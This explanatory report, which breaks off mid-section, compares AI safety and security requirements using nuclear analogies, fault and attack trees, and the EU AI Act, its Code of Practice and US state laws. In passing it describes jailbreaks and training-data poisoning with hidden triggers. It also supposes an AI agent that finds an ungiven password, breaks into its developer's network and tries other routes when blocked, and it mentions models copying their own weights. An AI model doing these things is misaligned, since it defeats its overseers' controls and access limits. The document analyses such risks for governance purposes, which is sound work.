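# Coordinating safety and security requirements for AI systems

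## What safety and security mean for an AI system

A safety requirement for an AI system is meant to prevent the system from harming people or its surroundings through accident, fault or unintended behaviour. A security requirement is meant to protect the system, its data or its weights (the files that hold what a model learned in training) from deliberate theft, tampering or misuse. The two can conflict. For example, a safety rule may require a hospital that depends on an AI model to keep several backup copies, so that a failed disk does not leave patients without it, but a security rule may require the hospital to keep as few copies as it can, because each extra copy gives a thief another place to steal the model from.

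Safety engineering dates from the 1950s and cyber security from the 1960s, according to McDermid's *AI Safety and Security* (2025). Engineers have long known that an attacker who exploits a software weakness can cause an accident, yet the two disciplines remain poorly integrated. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared how the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications industries define "safety" and "security", and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Cisco (2025), a vendor of security products, notes in its own framework that AI researchers, policymakers and practitioners also still define both terms inconsistently.

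### Weights and safeguards

A model's weights are the very large collection of numbers that a program adjusts during training until the model's outputs fit the examples. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model using ordinary software, without the training data or the developer's help. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) lists the weights among the assets an attacker may want, along with the training data, the computing infrastructure and the functions the system performs.

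Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help or acting outside its permission. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model further on examples of requests it should refuse. Other safeguards run alongside the model. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mentions OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard, which filter unsafe inputs and outputs. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained refusals, but not the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. The same is true of someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download, run and modify the weights.

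### Two tests, and where they disagree

One way to distinguish safety from security is by what needs protection. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes this distinction from systems engineering, where safety means preventing a system from harming its environment, and security means preventing agents or conditions in the environment from harming the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, credits a similar formula to Bloomfield and Rushby, and cautions that it shows the direction of the harm but is not a complete definition.

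The other way to distinguish safety from security is by cause. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) treats the presence of an intelligent and purposefully malicious adversary as the fundamental distinction. Weather and human error mostly stay within limits that a designer can anticipate, but an adversary looks for interactions outside those limits.

Nuclear regulation distinguishes safety from security largely by the cause of harm. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), quotes the IAEA glossary definitions then in force. Nuclear safety is the achievement of proper operating conditions and the prevention or mitigation of accidents, so as to protect workers, the public and the environment from "undue radiation hazards". Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage,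 intrusion and "other malicious acts" that involve nuclear or other radioactive material or the facilities that hold it. At a power plant both aim to prevent a large release of radioactive material, so they differ mainly in the events they address. Safety deals with events such as earthquakes, pipe breaks and misapplied procedures, while security deals with deliberate acts by people who intend to get round the protective measures. According to the IAEA's *what is meant by a cliff edge effect?*, the agency issued the 2022 glossary, its first attempt at harmonised guidance for both fields, as an interim edition because several terms, particularly in security, still need reconciling.

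Qi and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by what needs protection. Safety typically concerns harm that a system might inflict on the external environment, and security concerns protecting the system itself against malicious outsiders. They treat the cause of harm as a separate dimension, the threat model. Security work assumes an adversary, while safety work has mostly dealt with accidents but increasingly considers adversaries too. Lin and colleagues, writing a year later, distinguish the two by intent. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions". They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on data, algorithms or operations, which preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability (roughly, nobody reads or alters the system without permission, and it works when people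 need it).

Most cases come out the same under either test. Two kinds do not.

| | Harm to people or surroundings | Harm to the system, its data or its weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident or fault** | A self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian. Safety on both tests. | An engineer deletes the only copy of the weights. Security by what needs protection, safety by cause. |
| **Deliberate act** | A user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon. Safety by what needs protection, security by cause. | A thief copies the weights. Security on both tests. |

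The chatbot trick is a security matter under a requirement that covers deliberate misuse, and the deleted file becomes a safety matter once people depend on the system. Other writers avoid choosing between the two terms by treating one as part of the other. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety risk, and a post on the OECD's AI policy site, *safety and security are not the same*, describes security as the subgroup of safety that involves malicious actors. Qi and colleagues also cite security specialists who treat safety as part of security.

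The label matters because institutions divide their work by it, as Qi and colleagues describe in comparing how safety and security are governed. In aviation, safety governance covers aircraft standards and operating procedures, while security governance covers passenger screening and cockpit doors, with different experts and budgets. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems explicitly excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries, which a separate defence programme funded. This division can leave gaps. American medical device manufacturers already worked under a risk-management regime for safety, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use a single word for both ideas, so two governments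 could sign an agreement on "AI safety" with different scopes in mind. Emphasis can also shift within one language. Zhao recounts that in February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and stressed national security and criminal misuse.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Qi and colleagues' remaining point of comparison is how each discipline frames its problem, and here the difference is mathematical. Let d be a design, e a situation the system may meet in use, p(e) the probability of that situation, and L(d, e) the loss that follows if the system has design d. Safety work looks for the design with the smallest expected loss:

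minimise over d: the sum, over all situations e, of p(e) × L(d, e)

Security work has no use for p(e), because an adversary picks the situation. Let A be the set of attacks open to the adversary. The aim is then the design whose worst case is least bad:

minimise over d: the maximum, over all attacks a in A, of L(d, a)

Suppose an unusual input causes a system failure that costs one million dollars, and the input occurs by chance once in a million uses. The failure adds one dollar per use to the expected loss, so an engineer may reasonably spend the repair budget on a more common fault. But an attacker who can choose the input will send it every time. The worst-case loss per use is the full million dollars, and repairing the fault becomes the top priority.

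Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between safety and security with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. If noise alters the message, the number no longer matches and the receiver notices. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum that matches. To make deliberate changes detectable, the sender needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that the attacker doesn't have.

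The two framings also lead to different verdicts on the same work. Developers who train a model to refuse harmful requests collect many examples and lower the probability of a bad answer across them, which is expected-loss reasoning. Security researchers tend to reject a defence once a single attack designed against it succeeds. Qi and colleagues think this undervalues many safeguards. They cite a 2019 study by Hendrycks and Dietterich in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made image classifiers substantially more robust to common image corruptions. Such a defence may be worth requiring for safety even though nobody should rely on it for security.

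Neither quantity is easy to compute for a modern AI model. Khlaaf explains why p(e) is harder to estimate for software than for hardware. Electronic parts fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically, because of its design. Machine learning adds to the difficulty, since a model's design determines how it learns and not what it learns, and Khlaaf regards estimating its failure probabilities as an open problem. The worst case is hard to compute because attackers keep enlarging the set A. If A has no limits, hardly any design does well, so security engineers first write down what they assume an adversary can do. The IAEA presumes that the acceptable risk at a nuclear plant is the same whether an accident or an attack causes the event. That is a reasonable principle for AI too, but a developer who adopts it will have to compare an uncertain average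 with an uncertain maximum.

### Three hard cases

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Lin and colleagues classify jailbreaks as a security matter because the user intends to break the safeguard. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed on what AI security covers but not on what AI safety covers, and the broader definitions of safety included jailbreaks. The disagreement affects how seriously people take the problem. Critics of jailbreak research argue that the bomb instructions a tricked chatbot gives are naive and impractical, and so put nobody in more danger. Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard is worth protecting in itself, and that its failure is a security failure even while the resulting harm is moderate, because such failures will matter more as models become more capable.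 Both sides can be right, since the critics are estimating present harm and Qi and colleagues are assessing the strength of the safeguard.

Intent is still an unreliable guide here. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which casual users give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. A rule about jailbreaks is therefore easier to check if it specifies tests instead of a motive. One test would measure how often the model gives harmful help in response to ordinary requests, and another would measure how much effort a determined attacker needs to obtain it. Khlaaf observes that "red teaming", a cybersecurity term for a staged attack on an organisation's defences, has come to mean in AI a search for harmful outputs. Such a search explores potential harms but does not measure how well the model resists an attacker, so a developer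 that reports red teaming may not have tested the model's security.

An attacker can poison a training set by adding false or altered records, so that the trained model makes errors on particular inputs or carries a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Qi and colleagues treat this tampering as a breach of integrity, and Lin and colleagues also place it under security. But the harm may occur months later and far from the attacker, such as when a diagnostic model misreads a patient's scan. Careless labelling could have introduced the same false records and produced the same behaviour. Whoever investigates the misdiagnosis sees a fault first and can classify its cause only after tracing the data, if at all. For this reason, the post on the OECD's site calls for clear escalation paths from a safety incident to a security incident. If a rule required each incident to be assigned to one team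 at the outset, the choice would often be a guess.

An AI agent is a model that can act, for instance by running commands or operating other software. Suppose an agent, without any outsider's prompting, exceeds its permission by finding a password that nobody gave it and using it to enter a closed part of its developer's network. Qi and colleagues list uncontrolled rogue AIs among safety concerns, and Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives. Lin and colleagues describe only human adversaries, namely hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. Yet the agent has still broken into the developer's network. Classifying the incident by what needs protection makes it a matter of both safety and security, since the network is part of the surroundings that the agent harms and also a system that needs defending against it.

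Distinguishing safety from security by cause works no better, because it assumes that faults do not adapt. Unlike an earthquake, an AI agent pursuing a goal may try another route when one is blocked, whether or not anyone would call it malicious, and incidents in 2026 made this a practical question. An average over typical runs can understate the danger from such an agent, because it may search for and find a weakness that chance would almost never expose. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) uses safety as the umbrella term for unacceptable outcomes, accidental or adversarial, and places security under it. The case then counts as a safety problem, but the developer still has to correct the agent's training, as for any fault, and also restrict its access, isolate it and log its actions, as for an intruder.

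## Four ways a safety requirement and a security requirement can affect each other

A safety requirement and a security requirement can depend on each other (conditional dependency), support each other (mutual reinforcement), conflict (antagonism), or have no effect on each other (independence). Engineers use these terms when they study industrial control systems, the computers that run pipelines, power stations and similar plants. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) credits the classification to *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010). *Disentangling the relations between safety and security* (2009) had already described interactions ranging from reinforcement to strong antagonism.

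### Definitions and examples

*Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) defines conditional dependency as a system's safety depending on its security, or its security depending on its safety. Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević describe the more familiar direction in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, where they write that a connected safety-critical system "is not safe if it is not secure". Both directions occur in nuclear plants. If a plant has replaced analogue controls with digital ones, operators can rely on those controls in an accident only if no hacker has altered them. The IAEA also notes that protection against attack relies partly on structures that engineers may have installed for safety, such as barriers of steel and reinforced concrete. In AI, a safety rule might require a developer to log everything an agent does so that staff can catch its mistakes.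 The log is useful only if a security rule stops anyone, including the agent, from editing it. More broadly, a developer's safeguards depend on preventing other people from obtaining the model's weights.

Under mutual reinforcement, meeting a safety requirement helps meet a security requirement, or vice versa. A nuclear plant's containment building holds radioactive material in after an accident and also shields the reactor from an assault. Nuclear designers also follow a single failure criterion, which requires a safety function to keep working even if one set of equipment fails. They therefore install spare sets or sets of different types, so an attacker who wants to cause a radioactive release has to disable several targets. Restricting an AI agent's permissions has a similar double benefit. An agent that can read a customer database but not change it cannot wipe the database by mistake,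 or because an outsider tricked it with hidden instructions. Despite the name, the help may run in only one direction, so Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, recommend defining one-way reinforcement first.

Antagonism arises when safety and security requirements conflict. The IAEA's main example is the delay barrier, which slows intruders but can also hold up the fire brigade or block an evacuation route. Heavy bunkering can keep maintenance staff away from equipment they need to inspect, and guards' fighting positions can put critical safety equipment in the line of fire. A hospital that uses an AI model to read scans could face a similar conflict over who can switch the model off. A safety rule might let any doctor on duty do so when the model's answers look wrong, but a security rule would give that power to very few people, because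 otherwise anyone who stole a doctor's password could shut the service down.

Two requirements are independent when neither affects the other. The IAEA gives no example, but calibrating workers' radiation badges and vetting newly hired guards would probably qualify. An AI developer might likewise require its chatbot to tell users with chest pain to call an ambulance, and require visitors to its data centre to sign in. Separate teams can write and check such requirements without consulting each other. But people can easily mistake related requirements for independent ones. The IAEA warns that cutting the power to part of a plant for maintenance, which may seem to concern only engineers, may also disable surveillance systems. The plant then needs a compensatory measure, such as posting a guard, to restore the weakened protection.

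The same equipment can fall under more than one of these headings. The IAEA lists doors and barriers among the features that serve both safety and security, since a door can block radiation as well as intruders, but it also lists barriers among the features that obstruct firefighters. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* reports dramatic differences in how the same events interact in its case study. So an analyst has to classify a pair of requirements separately for each situation.

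How a safety requirement affects security also depends on the kind of attack. Spare equipment improves security at a power plant because the main concern there is sabotage, and a saboteur has to disable the spares too. Requiring backup copies of a model's weights, like those in the hospital example, reinforces security against sabotage for the same reason but undermines it against theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 0.1 chance of breaking into any given storage site, independent of what happens at the others. With one copy at one site, the chance of sabotage and the chance of theft are both 0.1. With copies at three sites, an attacker who tries them all has a 0.1³ = 0.001 chance of destroying every copy, but a 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 chance of stealing at least one.

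### Combining fault trees and attack trees

A plant or a large software system has too many requirements for anyone to compare every pair, so analysts draw diagrams of how things go wrong. A fault tree has the event to avoid at the top and its possible causes below. An OR gate means that any one of the events beneath it is enough to cause the event above it, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. The lowest events, called leaves, are single failures such as a broken lock. Engineers developed fault trees in the early 1960s, and in the 1990s security specialists adapted them into attack trees, whose leaves are single steps in an attack. Analysts use either kind of tree to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of leaves that cause the top event.

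Kolb and colleagues point out that analysts combine probabilities differently in fault trees and attack trees. At an OR gate in a fault tree, the analyst adds the probabilities of the events below and subtracts the overlap, because any of them may happen by chance. At an OR gate in an attack tree, the analyst takes only the largest probability, assuming that the attacker picks the best route. This reflects the difference between expected-loss and worst-case reasoning. Attack trees also often include the cost, effort and skill each step requires.

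Analysts have combined fault trees and attack trees in several ways. One method, from 2009, keeps the fault tree and attaches an attack tree to its leaves. For example, "the door lock fails" may be an ordinary fault or the goal of an attack with its own steps. Component fault trees mix failures and attacks freely in one diagram, which lets analysts keep using their existing software but makes trade-offs between safety and security hard to study. Attack-fault trees, from 2017, add the order of events and a profile of the attacker's resources and skills. Another method, Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMP), gives each leaf a small model of its possible states, such as working or failed for a component, and idle, active or successful for an attacker. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* describes how to use this method to rank the accidental and malicious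 risks to a pipeline.

Trees contain unwanted events, so an analyst first has to restate each requirement as the event that would violate it. For example, "People must be able to leave during a fire" becomes "someone is locked in during a fire". Kolb and colleagues then define how events relate. Event B conditionally depends on event A if A is enough to make B happen. Two events reinforce each other if they appear only together in the cut sets, as when both feed the same AND gate and harm follows only if both protections fail. To be independent, two events must not reinforce each other, and the probability that both happen must equal the product of their separate probabilities.

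Antagonism is harder to draw. Kolb and colleagues illustrate it with a standard example, a door that is unsafe in a fire if it is locked and insecure in a burglary if it is unlocked:

trapped = fire AND door locked

burgled = intruder AND NOT door locked

A tree needs a NOT gate to show a precaution that backfires. With only AND and OR gates, making a leaf less likely can never make the top event more likely. Kolb and colleagues are not quite consistent on this point. Their definitions imply that attaching plain attack trees to a fault tree cannot express antagonism, but in a later comparison they say this method can express it in one direction. Their definitions are the better guide, because the method cannot express antagonism without an added NOT gate.

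Their definition of antagonism is also too strict because it requires that at least one of the two unwanted events always occurs. On most days a building has neither a fire nor a burglar. A Bayesian network, which records how the probability of one event changes with another, gives a more natural definition. Under this definition, locking the door is antagonistic if it raises the chance that people are trapped and lowers the chance of a burglary.

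Li and Hankin define antagonism by measuring the effect of a change. An engineer lists the conditions that make a system safe, unsafe, secure or insecure. The safety degree is the number of safe conditions the system meets minus the number of unsafe ones, and the security degree is calculated the same way. A change reinforces safety or security if it raises one degree without lowering the other, and it is antagonistic if one degree rises while the other falls. Li and Hankin apply this to a hypothetical pipeline, whose pump and valve must both switch off when a sensor gives an abnormal reading. If an attacker jams the connections that carry the command, a backup reflex action switches them off. But a security patch accidentally blocks the reflex action, which removes a protection against accidents. The method can detect such conflicts automatically, but it counts every condition equally, so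 two trivial safety improvements could hide the loss of an emergency shutdown.

Kolb and colleagues searched three publication databases for work up to 2020 and compared 14 methods that model safety and security together. They checked each method against the four relations as given by Kriaa, Piètre-Cambacédès and colleagues (2015) in *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems*. Only five could express all four relations: attack-fault trees, BDMP, Bayesian networks, and two general languages for describing systems in logic, Alloy and Event-B. Alloy and Event-B cannot calculate probabilities. None of the 14 methods introduced a new element for representing interactions between safety and security, or a new measure of how strong an interaction is. Kolb and colleagues also found no large case studies. Most published examples were small illustrations,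 and the main exceptions were a medium-sized pipeline and an electrical grid. An analyst can use these methods to find a conflict, but has little evidence of how well they work on a system as large as a real plant or an AI developer's network.

### The locked door in numbers

Kolb and colleagues' Event-B model of the door has one rule that the door must open in a fire and another that it must stay shut in a burglary. Both rules can hold only if a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time, an assumption the researchers call unrealistic. Still, fires and burglaries rarely coincide by chance, so a lock that opens only when the fire alarm sounds should satisfy both rules nearly all the time.

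A calculation with invented figures appears to confirm this. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a fire and a 5% chance that an intruder tries the door. An ordinary lock traps people in 30% of fires and admits 10% of intruders. A lock that opens on the fire alarm traps people in only 1% of fires. It admits slightly more intruders, 12%, because a few arrive during a false alarm.

| Invented yearly figures | Ordinary lock | Lock that opens on the alarm | Same lock, intruder sets off the alarm |
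|---|---|---|---|
| People trapped in a fire | 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0030 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |
| Intruder gets in | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0050 | 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.0060 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.0500 |
| Total | 0.0080 | 0.0061 | 0.0501 |

The alarm-operated lock reduces the total by almost a quarter. A safety engineer would accept the small increase in burglaries for the much larger fall in the number of people trapped. For conflicts that a plant cannot avoid, the IAEA similarly recommends minimising the overall risk to the public.

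But an intruder who knows about the lock can set off the alarm himself, which Kolb and colleagues mention as an example of how attackers exploit safety features. The door then opens for him every time, and the total rises to 0.0501, more than six times the figure for the ordinary lock.

It was a mistake to treat 0.12 as fixed, because intruders change their behaviour once they learn how the lock works. The chance of an accidental fire is the same whichever lock the owner fits. If a share q of intruders know the trick, the total is 0.0061 + 0.044q, and the new lock is worse than the old one if q exceeds about 0.043, or roughly one intruder in 23. The owner can't reliably estimate q from past burglary records, because nobody had a reason to use the trick before the new lock existed.

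The alarm-operated lock may still be the right choice, because the totals count a trapped person and a burglary as equally bad, which few people would accept. If being trapped is w times as bad as a burglary, the lock is better even when every intruder uses the trick, as long as 0.0001w + 0.05 is less than 0.003w + 0.005. This holds when w is above about 15.5, and being trapped in a fire that could kill someone is easily that much worse than a burglary. The owner could also keep the lock and send a guard to the door whenever the alarm sounds.

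A combined tree remains useful here even though its probabilities are unreliable. An analyst who attaches an attack tree to the event "the alarm sounds" will probably think of an intruder setting it off, and can then ask what would stop the intruder. Multiplying small probabilities can hide the danger that an attacker will trigger an event deliberately. According to Kolb and colleagues, the developers of one version of component fault trees argued that an attack is very unlikely to succeed if it also needs several rare and independent accidents. This holds only if the attacker cannot cause the accidents. An AI service that switches to a weaker backup model when it detects a fault is vulnerable in the same way, because an attacker who prefers the weaker model can try to cause the fault.

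Nuclear regulators mostly avoid estimating the probability of an attack. According to the IAEA, security specialists customarily identify risks without probabilities because probabilistic techniques are difficult to apply to attacks. Instead, the state typically defines a design basis threat, the attack that the operator must be able to withstand. For the door, this would be an intruder who knows how the lock works, and the owner would have to show that the door and its guards could stop him.

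### Which relations researchers have studied

The alarm-operated lock is a safety measure that weakens security. Researchers have far more often studied how security affects safety, according to *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a systematic literature review of 213 publications. The review sorts and counts the types of relation these publications describe, and examines how the choice of relation and model affects what researchers analyse. It finds that the number of publications has risen sharply in recent years and that the models have become more varied. It also finds an emphasis on harmful relations, which it calls impairment and antagonism, and very little analysis of synergies, where safety and security help each other.

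These counts reflect how much researchers write about each relation, not how often it occurs in practice. Researchers have more reason to write about a conflict, which someone must resolve, than about a wall that serves both safety and security. The review also deals mainly with critical infrastructure and other systems in which software controls physical equipment, so the proportions may differ for AI models.

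The available methods may partly explain the imbalance. When analysts attach attack trees to the leaves of a fault tree, every path runs upwards from an attack to an accident. Kolb and colleagues note that such a model can show how safety depends on security but not the reverse. An analyst using it would see that a hacker could disable a sprinkler system, but might miss that an emergency exit gives the hacker a way into the building. Someone reviewing a proposed safety rule for AI would need to check separately whether it weakens security.

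The shortage of work on synergies matters because a measure that serves both purposes may cost less than two separate ones. The IAEA lists several such measures in nuclear plants. Passive systems, which work without an operator's intervention, leave less room for human error and may also be harder to tamper with. Designs that tolerate staff mistakes also give some protection against a malicious insider. Access records, which plants keep partly to control who enters, can also confirm that every worker has left in an evacuation.

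## How current AI laws and company policies set out the two kinds of requirement

AI laws and company policies mostly use clause-by-clause drafting, which puts safety and security duties in separate clauses and lets a developer comply with each one without considering its effect on the others. A joint requirement instead makes the regulated party assess and manage how a measure affects both safety and security before taking it. The closest provision in the European Union's AI Act is a single sentence about high-risk systems, and it does not apply yet. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models contain only parts of a joint requirement.

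Policymakers sometimes separate safety from security when they set a policy's scope, before drafting any requirements. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed a voluntary code of practice and focused mainly on cyber security risks to AI, "rather than wider issues such as safety", which other parts of government were handling. A company that follows such a code must still look elsewhere for its safety duties and identify for itself any conflicts between the two sets of requirements.

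### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. For safety, these systems must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", which may be achieved through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. For security, they must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. The hospital with several backup copies of its model could therefore meet the safety duty in a way that makes the security duty harder to meet, and Article 15 gives the provider no guidance on handling this conflict.

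Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to coordinating safety and security. It requires a provider choosing its risk management measures to give due consideration to the "effects and possible interaction resulting from the combined application of the requirements". Those requirements include Article 15, so the provider should consider how the backups affect confidentiality. But the provision covers interactions among all the requirements, including those on data, record-keeping and human oversight, and does not single out safety and security. It also sets no procedure and does not require a compensatory measure when one protection weakens another. Another article again treats the two halves of Article 15 separately, because a provider with a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity half.

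National market surveillance authorities will enforce these duties. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. They cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market. The relevant effects include harm to public health, safety and public security. *Article 55* requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible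 systemic risks at Union level" and, separately, to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A careful provider could include the side effects of its security measures in the risk assessment, but Article 55 has no equivalent of the sentence in Article 9.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. The Code is optional, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. But under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code's objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's unofficial edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with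 the Act.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to test and secure their models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement, which accompanies the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the experts warned that this threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

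In Commitment 5 of the chapter, which covers safety, signatories promise "appropriate safety mitigations" throughout a model's life. These must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. Examples in the text include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. Developers can choose from these or use other measures.

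Commitment 6, on security, is much more specific. Signatories must define a Security Goal, which lists the attackers their protections should stop. The list must include insiders and a standard outside attacker. This outsider is roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with good tools but no existing access. The list resembles the design basis threat in nuclear regulation, except that the developer, not the state, decides what to add to the required minimum. An appendix lists the protections, including a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption in storage and transit, background checks, and limits on how many people can reach the weights. A signatory may depart from a listed measure only if it adopts another that achieves the same objective.

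The two commitments also differ in scope. Commitment 6, unlike Commitment 5, exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, because stealing it would give a thief little that is not already freely available.

The Code also settles how to classify the hard cases, at least for its signatories. Resistance to jailbreaks falls under safety mitigations. A model copying its own weights out of storage falls under security, because the Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as people. Training data falls under both safety and security, because developers may filter it to prevent undesirable behaviour and must check it for signs of tampering.

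The difference between a loose safety commitment and a detailed security commitment affects what happens when they conflict. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares regulation by high-level principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with regulation by specific rules. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date more easily than principles and can encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles for frontier AI, under close oversight, and adding rules over time, though it acknowledges that the right level of detail varies between requirements. Security was a plausible place to start with rules, because good practice in protecting files is older than good practice in controlling a model's behaviour. But a developer who has to choose between an "appropriate" safety measure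 and a listed security measure will probably keep the listed one, because an inspector can more easily see when it is missing.

A developer could avoid that outcome by replacing the listed measure. If limiting access to the weights would shut out researchers who study the model for hidden faults, the developer could instead give them closely supervised access and justify the substitution in the report it must send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. However, the developer has to show only that the substitute meets the security objective, and nobody has to show that the researchers can still do their work.

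Two other parts of the chapter do address how safety and security interact. One concerns people who evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities and need deeper access than ordinary users. In deciding what access is adequate, signatories must "take into account the potential risks to model security" and protect the evaluations accordingly. This is a small joint requirement, but it applies in only one direction, because no matching sentence requires a developer to consider how a new security measure will affect evaluation.

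The other is a cycle of reassessment. If a developer finds a model's systemic risk unacceptable, it must add safety or security mitigations, then identify, analyse and judge the risks again before going ahead. A developer must also review its whole framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes in risk have materially undermined it. One example in the text is mitigations that have become much less effective. Either step could reveal that one protection has damaged another, but the developer doesn't have to check for this.

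### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

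Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. The third is mitigating potential catastrophic risks, and the seventh is cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Others include the risks of a developer's internal use of its models, and whether mitigations are adequate when it decides to deploy one. None covers how mitigation and cybersecurity affect each other. A developer could discuss this under adequacy, but a framework that omitted it would still cover all ten subjects.

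SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state an intent "to create more transparency". A developer must publish a framework describing its approach and follow it, but does not have to reach a level of protection set by the state. It must update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* notes that the Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties. Developers may redact the published framework to protect cybersecurity, among other reasons, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. This exception addresses a conflict between openness and protection.

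New York's RAISE Act was at first stronger. As passed by the legislature in 2025, it required "reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections, and safeguards" and barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The advocacy group ARI praised these provisions in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and argued that the act would give the public recourse against companies that fail to protect them. The ban on unreasonable risk could have implicitly covered conflicts between safety and security requirements. If a security measure had made a model more dangerous overall, a court could have considered that result without deciding which clause the measure fell under.

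New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, with a published framework at its centre. The final version therefore shares California's structure, in which one document covers mitigation and the protection of model weights as separate subjects. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

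A developer can already write a single document for both the EU and California. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template that combines the requirements of the Code and SB 53. METR interprets the Code as requiring a framework to explain how the developer will meet both the safety and the security commitments. Putting both plans in one document makes conflicts between them easier for readers to find, but the developer still has no duty to find them before readers do.

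Other initiatives have focused on who does the checking. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have created a register of AI auditors. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor who sees both the safety and the security work could notice a conflict between them, but only if the audit covers how one affects the other.

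### Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies

Company policies helped establish the practice of tying protections to capability. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2024, set thresholds for dangerous abilities. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. A model that reached this threshold needed both stronger safeguards against misuse (the deployment standard) and stronger protection of its weights (the security standard). Anthropic applied both standards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

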